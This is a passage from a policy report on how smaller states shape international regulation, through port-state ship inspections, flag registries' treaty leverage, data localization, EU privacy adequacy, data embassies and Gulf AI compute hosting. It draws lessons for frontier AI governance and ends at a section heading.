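After the Amoco Cadiz spill, European maritime authorities agreed in Paris in 1982 to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), now has 27 active members, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Similar agreements cover most other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspection program.

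Before a ship arrives, a shared database rates its risk by its age, type, flag, operator, inspection history and other factors. Officers aim to inspect high-risk ships about every six months, ordinary ones about once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag state is on the Paris MoU's White List and has undergone an IMO audit.

The officer who boards the ship first checks its certificates and general condition. If the officer has clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match its certificates, they inspect it in more detail. In 2025 officers made 16,474 inspections and found at least one fault in 60% of them, most often in fire safety.

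If the faults make the ship unsafe, the officer detains it until the crew or a repair yard fixes them, and the owner bears the cost of the delay. Officers detained ships 688 times in 2025. A ship can also be banned from every port in the region if it is detained repeatedly, leaves port while detained, or fails to go to the repair yard officers named. There were 19 bans in 2025, the most since 2019.

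Once a treaty is in force and the main ports apply it, ships that trade there have to comply even if the country whose flag they fly hasn't ratified it. The main safety and pollution conventions require port officers to give these ships no more favorable treatment than ships from countries that have ratified.

The Paris MoU then publishes the results for each ship and ranks the flags. It compares each flag's detentions over three years with the number it would have if officers detained its ships in 7% of inspections. A flag reaches the White List if it does better than that by more than chance would explain. For N inspections, the most detentions it can have is:

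White List limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

Liberian ships had 6,319 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would mean 442 detentions, and the allowance for chance lowers the White List limit to 408. Officers detained Liberian ships 276 times, so Liberia qualified easily. A similar allowance is added to 442 to set the Black List limit, so Liberia would have gone on that list if it had more than 476 detentions. Flags between the two limits go on the Grey List.

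| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The White List is not very selective. It includes 40 of the 69 ranked flags, and a flag can be worse than average and still qualify, because the test uses a 7% detention rate rather than the actual average of about 4%. Liberia and Panama both had above-average detention rates in 2025. The test also allows for chance, which favors large registries. South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but is on the Grey List, because its 219 inspections are too few to rule out good luck.

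### Why the large registries improved

Suppose a cargo ship earns $20,000 a day, so a five-day detention costs its owner $100,000, not counting repairs. If the ship is well kept, with a 3% chance of detention at each inspection, and is rated low-risk, with one inspection every two years, the expected loss is $1,500 a year. If moving to a bad flag makes the same ship high-risk, with two inspections a year, the expected loss rises to $6,000. For a badly kept ship inspected just as often, with a 30% chance of detention each time, it is $60,000.

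The owner of a well-kept ship has a modest reason to avoid bad flags, and the extra inspections they bring take up the crew's time. Charterers and insurers also look at inspection records. Good ships therefore tend to leave a blacklisted registry, and the ships that remain worsen its record.

Every detention counts toward a registry's ranking, which determines how often officers inspect its whole fleet. A large registry therefore has a reason to turn away some bad ships, because they can bring more inspections for its other customers. Panama adopted age limits after finding that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, according to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. Its fleet shrank by 1.9%, partly because it also removed tankers linked to sanctioned trade.

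Panama moved from the Grey List to the White List in the latest ranking, but the age limits probably don't explain the change. Its detention rate rose slightly in 2025, from 5.2% to 5.4%. Its position improved mainly because a worse year dropped out of the three-year period.

The biggest registries now advertise their inspection rankings. *Big Three* (2026), a trade article in The Maritime Executive, attributes their growth partly to White List performance and predictable pricing. Port inspections don't account for all of the improvement in safety, since treaties became stricter and newer ships replaced older ones over the same decades. But without the inspections and published rankings, registries would have had little commercial reason to care how their ships performed.

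Open registries survived and kept their tax and crewing advantages. As with the minimum tax on multinationals, other governments made one form of undercutting less profitable but let small countries keep the rest of the business.

### How a registry can bring a treaty into force

Many shipping treaties take effect only when enough countries have ratified them and those countries' fleets make up a set share of world tonnage. The threshold reassures early ratifiers that their ships won't be the only ones paying to meet the new standard. It also gives unusual influence to a few small countries with large registries, such as Liberia, whose fleet has more tonnage than almost all of Europe's.

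The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets minimum conditions for seafarers, needed ratification by 30 countries with 33% of world tonnage to take effect. Liberia ratified it first, followed by the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama. Together with Norway, these countries had met the tonnage requirement by early 2009, but the convention did not reach 30 ratifications until 2012. The registries that critics blamed for poor labor conditions did more than most traditional maritime countries to bring the convention into force.

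The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling is a fuller example of how conditions for entry into force work. Most old ships end up in South Asian yards, where workers can be exposed to asbestos, toxic residues and explosions. The convention requires ships bound for recycling to carry an inventory of hazardous materials, yards to prepare a plan for each ship, and governments to make sure their yards comply. Countries adopted it in 2009 with three conditions for entry into force. All three were met on 26 June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023).

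| Condition | Required | After Bangladesh and Liberia joined |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 15 | 22 |
| Their share of world gross tonnage | 40% | 45.81% |
| Their annual recycling volume, as a share of their own fleet | 3% | 3.31% |

An earlier IMO table shows 17 parties with 29.77% of tonnage. Five more countries added 16 percentage points, mostly from Liberia. Panama had already joined. Without Liberia, the convention would have had more than enough countries but well under the required 40% of tonnage. Seatrade Maritime reported that Bangladesh met the recycling condition, so neither Liberia nor Bangladesh could have met the treaty's remaining conditions alone.

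The third condition compares recycling volume with the parties' own fleet, so a registry could also have delayed the treaty by joining it. The 22 countries had recycled up to 23.8 million gross tons a year. That was 3.31% of their combined fleet, which implies a fleet of about 720 million gross tons. The same recycling volume would meet the 3% requirement only for a fleet of up to about 795 million. A new member with more than roughly 5% of the world fleet and no recycling yards would have pushed the ratio below 3%. The Marshall Islands, which has more than twice that share, was not yet a party.

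The Marshall Islands and Pakistan joined after the conditions for entry into force had been met but before the convention took effect on 26 June 2025. By then it had 24 parties with 57.15% of world tonnage, according to SWZ Maritime's *Hong Kong Convention for ship recycling enters into force* (2025).

Bangladesh needed help to join, and got it from an IMO project on which Norway had spent about $4 million since 2015. The project drew up a legal roadmap and trained 900 yard workers and others, and participants in a 2023 meeting confirmed that it played a significant role in the government's decision. Liberia had to change much less at home to join, since it has no comparable recycling industry.

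The convention took 16 years to enter into force, and campaigners object that it still allows yards to take ships apart on tidal beaches. But its parties include India, Bangladesh and Türkiye, which did 80% of the world's ship recycling in 2025 by UNCTAD's count. Whether conditions in their yards improve now depends on each country's own inspectors.

Liberia had this leverage because the treaty counted tonnage, and Liberia has a lot of it. A treaty on frontier AI that counted chips or models would give most rule-taking countries no such leverage.

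### How the same countries can block a rule

Governments usually update shipping treaties through tacit acceptance. Under the main safety convention, this means an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of world tonnage do. The process usually takes 18 to 24 months. Before the IMO adopted it, governments had to accept each amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments to the 1960 safety convention adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect.

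Tacit acceptance stops inactive governments from holding up a rule, but it leaves large registries with a possible veto. The main pollution convention has a similar 50% tonnage threshold, and Lloyd's List pointed out that only a few countries together could reach it. The three largest registries have about 45% of the world's carrying capacity. The veto is based on gross tonnage, a slightly different measure, but these registries would still need few allies.

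This became important when the IMO tried to put a price on shipping's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It set two levels of target for the emissions intensity of ships' fuel from 2028. Ships that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would have gone to a fund to help developing countries, among others, adopt cleaner shipping.

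Formal adoption needed a two-thirds majority, and the United States campaigned hard against it before the October meeting. *US Threatens States that Back IMO Net-Zero Framework* (Shakil and Baertlein 2025, Reuters) reports that three cabinet secretaries threatened countries that supported the plan with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. They also raised the possibility of barring ships that flew those countries' flags from American ports. European delegates said American negotiators had threatened some of them personally, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*.

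On 17 October, before the vote on adoption could take place, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the discussion for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Panama, China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted to adjourn. Greece, Cyprus and Japan had also supported it but abstained. If four of the 57 had voted against the motion, it would have failed on a tie.

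A threat to close ports is especially serious for an open registry because shipowners have little attachment to its flag and can quickly switch to another. If its ships lost access to American ports, the registry could lose much of its fleet. The United States was now using port access, which had given registries a reason to enforce safety rules, to press them to oppose a climate rule.

American pressure was probably not the only cause. Liberia had opposed adoption before the vote, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), and many of the registries' customers disliked the plan. The threats are a more likely explanation for Panama's reversal than for China's or India's.

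The registries continued their opposition in 2026. In February, Liberia, Panama and Argentina proposed a replacement without emissions pricing, arguing that the existing targets could lead to $300 billion in penalties by 2035, according to ENGINE's *More states want to consider Liberian proposal without GHG pricing*. In April, the three largest registries signed an industry letter urging governments to consider alternatives, as Riviera's *Top three flag states call on IMO to look at alternatives* reported. The Marshall Islands' registry signed even though the country's government had led the early calls for climate action in shipping, which shows that the commercial interests of a small state's registry can conflict with the state's diplomacy.

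The IMO's environment committee met again in London and finished on 4 December 2026 without voting on the framework. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April. Under this outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than originally planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

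The new text is also weaker. It starts with a single set of targets that would split into two at an unspecified date, and it lets companies that miss them invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), companies could earn a return on those investments. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would make later work on guidelines and verification harder.

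Port states can act without waiting for this process. Since 2024 the EU has charged for emissions from large ships that call at its ports, whatever flag they fly. It can't charge for voyages between non-EU countries, so a regional rule covers only part of what a global one would.

### Sanctioned tankers and false flags

Ships that avoid strict countries' ports largely escape the system, as many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil do. A tanker can load in Russia, pass through the Danish straits and unload in Asia without calling at a port where a Paris MoU member would inspect it. The coastal states it passes have limited powers to stop it, because international law protects a foreign ship's right of passage.

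These tankers barely appear in European inspection figures. Only 2.7% of oil tanker inspections in 2025 led to a detention, well below the average for all ships, but officers could inspect only the tankers that came into port. Gabon's registry grew rapidly after 2022 by taking tankers that more careful registries didn't want, yet Paris MoU officers inspected two Gabonese ships in 2025. The Paris MoU warns that ships operating outside legitimate oversight may be substandard and pass along its members' coasts without making port calls.

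Pressure on the large registries contributed to this shift. When the United States or the EU sanctions a tanker, a registry that values its access to Western ports and banks has good reason to remove the ship, as Panama did with ships in the Iranian trade. The owner then looks for a registry that cares less about that access. Bank deposits moved in a similar way when tax havens signed information treaties one at a time.

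Some owners no longer use a real registry. They claim the flag of a country that never registered the ship, or buy certificates from a company that falsely claims to act for a country. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Helsinki, counted 113 vessels in the Russian oil trade that flew a false flag during the first nine months of 2025. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's governing committee discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates, according to Marine Link's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

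A ship flying a false flag has no government responsible for inspecting it, checking its crew's qualifications or investigating an accident. If an old tanker without valid insurance spills its cargo, the coastal state may find nobody to pay for the cleanup. Open registries first got their bad reputation from these same dangers, but now there may be no flag state to pressure. Conditions on port access don't bind an owner who doesn't need the port, just as conditions on selling AI models don't bind a developer that uses its model only in-house.

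False flags carry a legal risk for the owner. A ship without a valid nationality loses much of a flag's protection, and a warship may board it on the high seas to check its status. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala because it had no valid flag. In December 2025 American forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela, and Guyana confirmed that the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. Such operations need ships, intelligence and a willingness to risk confrontation with Russia or another state, so governments can't use them as routinely as port inspections.

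Governments have also started to target the businesses behind lax registries. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned the company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's international registry. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the IMO's legal committee is preparing guidelines on ship registration, partly to address fraud. These voluntary guidelines may help a small maritime authority check an applicant's history and keep track of private agents acting in its name, but they can't change how fake registries behave.

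## Data localization and copied privacy law: control over territory without control over firms

Many rule-taking countries have put stricter requirements on companies that handle data, unlike tax havens and open registries, which attract foreign business with looser rules. Some require companies to store or process data inside the country, a policy called data localization. Others have copied the EU's strict privacy law. Localization gives a government power over servers but not over the company that runs them, and a copied law does little until someone enforces it.

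### Three kinds of localization rule

Localization rules differ mainly in whether data can also leave the country. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a paper for the OECD, sorts them into three categories. Storage-only rules require a local copy but allow copies abroad. Conditional-transfer rules require local storage and let data leave if the company meets set conditions. Full localization forbids transfers unless officials authorize them.

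Vietnam has a storage-only rule. Its new Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 July 2026 and kept the localization duties of the 2018 law, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Law on Cybersecurity Comes into Operation on 1 July 2026*. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) requires Vietnamese companies to store users' personal information and account data, such as email addresses and login records, in Vietnam. The minister of public security can order a foreign company to store this data locally and open a branch only if people have used its service to break the cybersecurity law and it has failed to comply with three written requests for help within six months. The company then has 12 months to carry out the order. The decree's storage rules don't forbid copies abroad, although a separate privacy law sets conditions on transfers.

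Russia's rule probably still allows conditional transfer. Companies already had to process Russian citizens' personal data first in databases in Russia, and since July 2025 the law has also banned them from using foreign databases when they collect it. *Toughening the requirement for localisation of personal data* (2025), by the law firm Seamless Legal, says that on a literal reading companies can still send the data abroad afterwards if they meet the legal requirements for transfers. But *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025), by another law firm, EPAM, warns that the change could amount to an almost complete ban on foreign servers.

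India applies full localization to payment data. A company can process a payment abroad, but it must bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The main exception is that a company can keep a copy of the domestic part of a cross-border payment's data abroad.

Del Giovane and colleagues counted 96 localization measures in 40 countries as of early 2023, nearly half of them introduced after 2015. More than two-thirds were full localization measures, which made up 91% of measures in non-OECD countries and 35% in OECD countries. *Restrictions on International Data Flows Have Doubled in Four Years* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, used a broader count and found an increase from 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 to 144 in 62 countries in 2021.

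These counts depend on how researchers classify each law. For example, Del Giovane and colleagues treat Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 as full localization, although the regulation lets private companies store data abroad if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them. The US government's 2026 report on trade barriers listed more than 30 countries that restrict cross-border data. Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, found about 50% more references to cloud and localization rules in that report than in its 2025 edition. Some of that increase probably reflects American interest in the subject rather than new laws.

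Countries with strong digital services exports have fewer strict data localization rules. Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth (2026), in *Data Sovereignty*, found this pattern in data on more than 150 countries from 2005 to 2024. They tested whether the link was causal by using differences in terrain that affect digital competitiveness. A country with few digital exporters has less to lose from localization, just as a tax haven with few firms of its own loses little by cutting its tax rate.

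### What localization costs and whether it improves security

The best estimates of the economic cost of data localization come from a model in OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). If every country required local storage but allowed transfers, world GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. If they also banned transfers in finance, telecommunications and IT services, it would fall by 0.5%. A ban on transfers in every sector would reduce GDP by 4.5%. Removing existing localization rules would raise world GDP by only 0.18%, but low-income countries could gain more than 1%.

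These scenarios are hypothetical and rest partly on companies' answers to a questionnaire. Companies thought localization could raise their data-management costs by 15% to 55%, but they oppose the rules and so had a reason to estimate high. The model also assumes that localization does not increase trust, because where data is stored doesn't necessarily determine how well it is protected. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the model could only show costs.

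The evidence on security is weaker and comes mostly from companies themselves. Del Giovane and colleagues report that localization makes it harder for cloud and payment firms to share information about attacks, detect fraud and keep working when one site fails. Ukraine's experience supports the last point. Its law required some government data to stay on servers in the country until parliament relaxed the requirement about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. Officials then hurried to copy important databases to foreign clouds.

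But local storage can make it harder for a hostile government to seize data, and no study seems to have measured the net effect on breaches. The risk is clearer for frontier AI, because a rule that made developers keep copies of a model's weights in every country would give thieves more places to steal them from. Current localization rules mainly cover records and user data.

### What a government can do with a local server

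A server inside the country gives the government a legal basis for claiming authority over a foreign company's activity. Officials can inspect the building, seize the machines or order local staff to hand over records. India's central bank requires companies to store payment data in the country so that it has "unfettered access" for supervision, according to Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India*. Companies must also have their storage audited, and foreign regulators need the bank's approval to see the data, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data*.

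Data localization rules can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. In Vietnam, companies must give user data to the cybersecurity police within 24 hours of a request, or within three hours in an emergency. The authorities can block foreign services that refuse to store data locally or that share anti-state content (Bach Duong, 2026, *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms*).

A foreign company that stores data locally still writes the software, decides when to update it and usually controls the encryption keys. If the keys are abroad, police who seize a server may get only unreadable data. The company also remains subject to its home government. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American providers control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee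 that data on French citizens would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said this had not happened.

Some governments have therefore started to regulate ownership as well as location. Geist describes a Canadian proposal to keep government cloud data in Canada, with providers that foreign laws can't force to hand it over. France's standard for sensitive government data requires the provider to be at least 61% EU-owned. Few rule-taking countries have a domestic cloud company good enough to make such a requirement practical.

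A government can also require access without requiring local storage. In 2015 Denmark stopped requiring companies to keep their accounting records in the country, provided that Danish authorities could still get them. This works well when a company has an office, customers or money in Denmark that it doesn't want to lose, but a promise of access is hard to enforce against a company with nothing there.

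Threatening to block a service may therefore give a government more leverage over a company than having the company's server in the country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a company complies or evades, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and the company can ultimately leave the market. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not storing Russians' data locally, and LinkedIn stayed out. A frontier developer that Vietnam blocked would lose its Vietnamese customers, but it could train and release the same model everywhere else.

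Trade pressure further limits what small countries can demand. El Salvador used to require companies to store credit histories on site but allowed cloud storage after American trade negotiators raised the issue. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) argues that such trade agreements restrict governments' ability to protect privacy, national security and competition in AI. This objection is strongest where a country has no other way to supervise a foreign firm.

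### How the EU rewards countries that match its privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets companies send personal data outside Europe if it will still be protected. Normally they must sign standard contracts and check whether the other country's surveillance laws would undermine those contracts.

An adequacy decision removes most of that work. The European Commission examines a country's privacy law, the independence of its regulator, people's access to courts and the government's powers to access data. If protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, companies can send data there almost as if it were another member state. A country that wants to host call centers or cloud services for European clients therefore has a commercial reason to match EU rules. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and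 can withdraw it. The EU's highest court has also struck down two arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

South Korea shows that this reward can change a regulator as well as a statute. Its privacy authority was not independent enough for the EU, so in 2020 the government gave it independence and wider powers. The adequacy decision followed in 2021. In 2022 the authority fined Google and Meta a combined total of about 100 billion won (roughly $70 million).

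Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man also have adequacy decisions, although all three built their economies partly on low taxes. Small states can profit from strict rules in one field and lax ones in another. Adequacy works somewhat like the Paris MoU's White List, since both make business easier for countries that meet an outside standard. But port officers inspect thousands of ships a year, while the Commission reviews a country's whole system only every few years and could miss a decline in enforcement.

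The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023, many of them influenced by EU law. The EU has granted adequacy to fewer than 20 countries and territories, so most governments that adopted such laws have not received that reward.

The United States has started to seek adequacy decisions as trade concessions. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to recognize American data protection as adequate, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The trade agreement the two governments signed in February 2026 includes that commitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Indonesia made the commitment before it had set up its own data protection authority, which would normally assess another country's protections and still existed only in a draft regulation, according to Rajah &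 Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*.

### Whether countries enforced the laws they copied

Long delays in enforcing privacy laws are common. India published its privacy act in August 2023 but issued the detailed rules only in November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India*. The law firm JSA (2025) explains that companies' main duties, such as securing data and reporting breaches, don't apply until May 2027. Vietnam issued a privacy decree in April 2023, and Kaohoon International's *Vietnam* describes "visible delays" in enforcing it before a full law replaced it in January 2026.

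Brazil did more with its law. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models or face a daily fine. The authority lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to opt out. A rule-taking country had used an EU-style law to change a frontier developer's behavior, but the change concerned whose posts Meta could use, not how it tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

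Individual cases suggest that an independent regulator and a large market, both of which Brazil and South Korea had, matter more than how closely a law's text follows the GDPR. These cases can't show how most copied laws have fared.

### Ireland: a lax enforcer inside a strict regime

Even the original law, the GDPR, has had an enforcement problem. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cases that affect people across the EU. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the biggest cases. Ireland also collects a lot of corporate tax from these companies, which gives its government a reason not to drive them away.

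The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued that Ireland was holding up enforcement for the whole EU. Its *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) found that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Spain produced ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland on a smaller budget, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland is 'worst bottleneck' for enforcing EU data privacy law*. The ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) reported that Ireland had finished only eight big investigations by May 2023. Ireland settled 83% of cross-border complaints through "amicable resolution", according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023).

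Ireland has to send its draft decisions to other countries' regulators, who can object. If the regulators can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides by vote. The ICCL found that the board had overruled 67% of Ireland's decisions in these investigations, a figure the group corrected from 75%. In 2021, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, and after the board intervened the fine was €225 million.

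The Irish regulator rejected the criticism. It said that it had concluded most of the cross-border complaints it led, that large investigations had to follow fair procedures to survive appeals, and that it had issued two-thirds of all fines in Europe in 2022. That share is less impressive than it sounds, because Ireland leads most of the cases that can produce very large fines and the board had increased several of those fines.

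The Irish regulator's later record is stronger. In May 2023, a week after the ICCL's report, it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It had proposed only to stop the transfers, but the board insisted on a fine. It then fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and other regulators didn't object to either draft decision. The TikTok case was largely about staff in China who could open European users' data remotely, which again shows how little a server's location can reveal about who controls the data. Companies have appealed the largest fines, which Ireland can't collect while the appeals are pending.

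The Irish regulator's early delays let technology companies continue disputed practices for years. Lancieri and colleagues say that the companies "captured" the regulator, but the recent fines make that too strong a description of the whole period. The other regulators could overrule a weak draft decision, but if Ireland had not written one, they could do little except use an urgency procedure.

The EU avoided this weakness when it wrote its rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission enforces those rules itself, so a developer can't get a more lenient regulator by moving its European headquarters. The risk is that the Commission's AI Office, which is small, will be too slow to enforce the rules against any developer.

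### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law. The first came from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia wanted copies of its essential government databases to survive an invasion or a large cyberattack. It keeps them in a government data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part or search its servers without Estonian permission. Ordinary diplomatic law didn't clearly cover a room of servers, so the two governments negotiated a separate treaty.

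Saudi Arabia has proposed opening a similar arrangement to private business. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the three types of hub the law would create. A foreign government would operate a "private hub" by itself, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Companies would operate "extended" and "virtual" hubs, where foreign law would govern customers' data and Saudi courts could help enforce foreign orders. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), and Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted it since.

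A data embassy is under one country's law but on another country's territory, like a foreign ship in port. The host country's officials can board such a ship and detain it if it is unsafe, but Luxembourg gave up the equivalent power over Estonia's servers. If a host did the same for a commercial data center, only the foreign government could inspect it, and its inspectors might be thousands of kilometers away.

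This matters little in Luxembourg, because the data is Estonia's own and Estonia has every reason to protect it. But a hub that trains or runs frontier models for a private company could endanger people in other countries. Applying a foreign law there would settle which courts hear a dispute and whose orders the operator must obey, which is clearer than having two governments issue conflicting demands, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone checks the site's security. If the chosen law were American, it would also add few safety duties, because the binding American rules for frontier developers come from a few states and mostly require disclosure.

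If Saudi Arabia let companies choose from many countries' laws, some governments might offer lax ones to attract business, as some do with ship registration. Restricting the choice to countries with a working regulator would reduce that risk. An agreement could also let the host inspect physical security and cut the power in an emergency without reading customers' data. These terms could make it clearer who is responsible for a data embassy, but a hub that the host cannot inspect and the foreign government rarely visits would have less oversight than an ordinary data center.

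## Hosting frontier compute in the Gulf: who controls a data center abroad

A data center is much harder to move than a ship's registration or a bank deposit, so the country where it stands has real power over it. But one company may own the chips inside, another may run them, and a third may use them to build models. These companies may answer to different governments. A data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, has all of these complications and will be large enough to train frontier models.

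### Who builds, owns and uses Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium behind it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the brother of the Emirati president. A week later, OpenAI announced that its first Stargate cluster outside the United States would use 1 gigawatt of the campus's capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

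According to the partners' joint press release, G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. It is less clear who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, thinks G42 probably owns them and lists OpenAI as the user. The companies have not published the contracts between them.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, reported that no capacity was running yet. It projected 200 megawatts in December 2026, with the computing power of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the full gigawatt in January 2028, equal to about 2 million H100s. These dates are uncertain because Epoch's newest satellite image was a year old and showed only two partly finished buildings, with no clear sign of others. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure for 2026,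 500 megawatts, but it covers the whole campus and may include other buildings.

Even the first 200 megawatts of chips would be enough for frontier training. At full speed, they could do about 5 × 10^20 operations a second. A training run that achieved 30% of that would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in less than 19 hours. OpenAI has mostly described the site as a way to provide computing power to people within 2,000 miles, which suggests running finished models more than training new ones. Either use would require a copy of the model's weights in Abu Dhabi.

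### What the United States required before it sent chips

American companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates since late 2023, and American officials used this requirement to change how G42 did business. G42 had invested in Chinese technology companies and filled its data centers with Huawei equipment. It sold its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese firms, and its representatives said it scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their own staff saw workers removing Huawei equipment.

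These statements come from *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, whose researchers visited the country in late 2024. They were not fully convinced, because Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. China also had not complained publicly about Huawei losing business, which made the researchers wonder whether the two governments had a quiet understanding.

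Some of the American conditions are public, but many are known only from news reports or in outline:

| Date | What happened | How much is public |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with an assurance agreement on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI | The subjects, but apparently not the full text |
| Late 2024 | The United States approved chips for a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates | News reports only; Axios reported that Microsoft had to keep out staff of organizations headquartered in China |
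| May 2025 | The two governments agreed on a framework for much larger chip sales | The framework's existence; the reported limit for G42, Oracle or both was 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 | The number, but not the detailed security and reporting conditions |
| July 2026 | The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for approved buyers | The full rule |

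The July rule largely replaced case-by-case licences with a list of approved companies. The department moved the Emirates into a more trusted group of countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Emirati government and approved companies can now get advanced chips without a licence. The list includes G42 and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The company that receives the chips and everyone who will use them must be approved, and exporters must still check buyers and keep records, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

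American guidance from May 2026, described in a legal article on Mondaq, confirmed that the licence requirement applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it receives the chips. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by opening an office in Abu Dhabi.

The threat of withholding chips seems to have changed G42's behavior before it received many of them. But almost all the known conditions concern who can access the chips. None is known to require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, except possibly the Microsoft agreement's terms on responsible AI. The department's stated reasons for relaxing the rules in July were mostly about defense, including Emirati support during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February.

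### Four kinds of authority over one building

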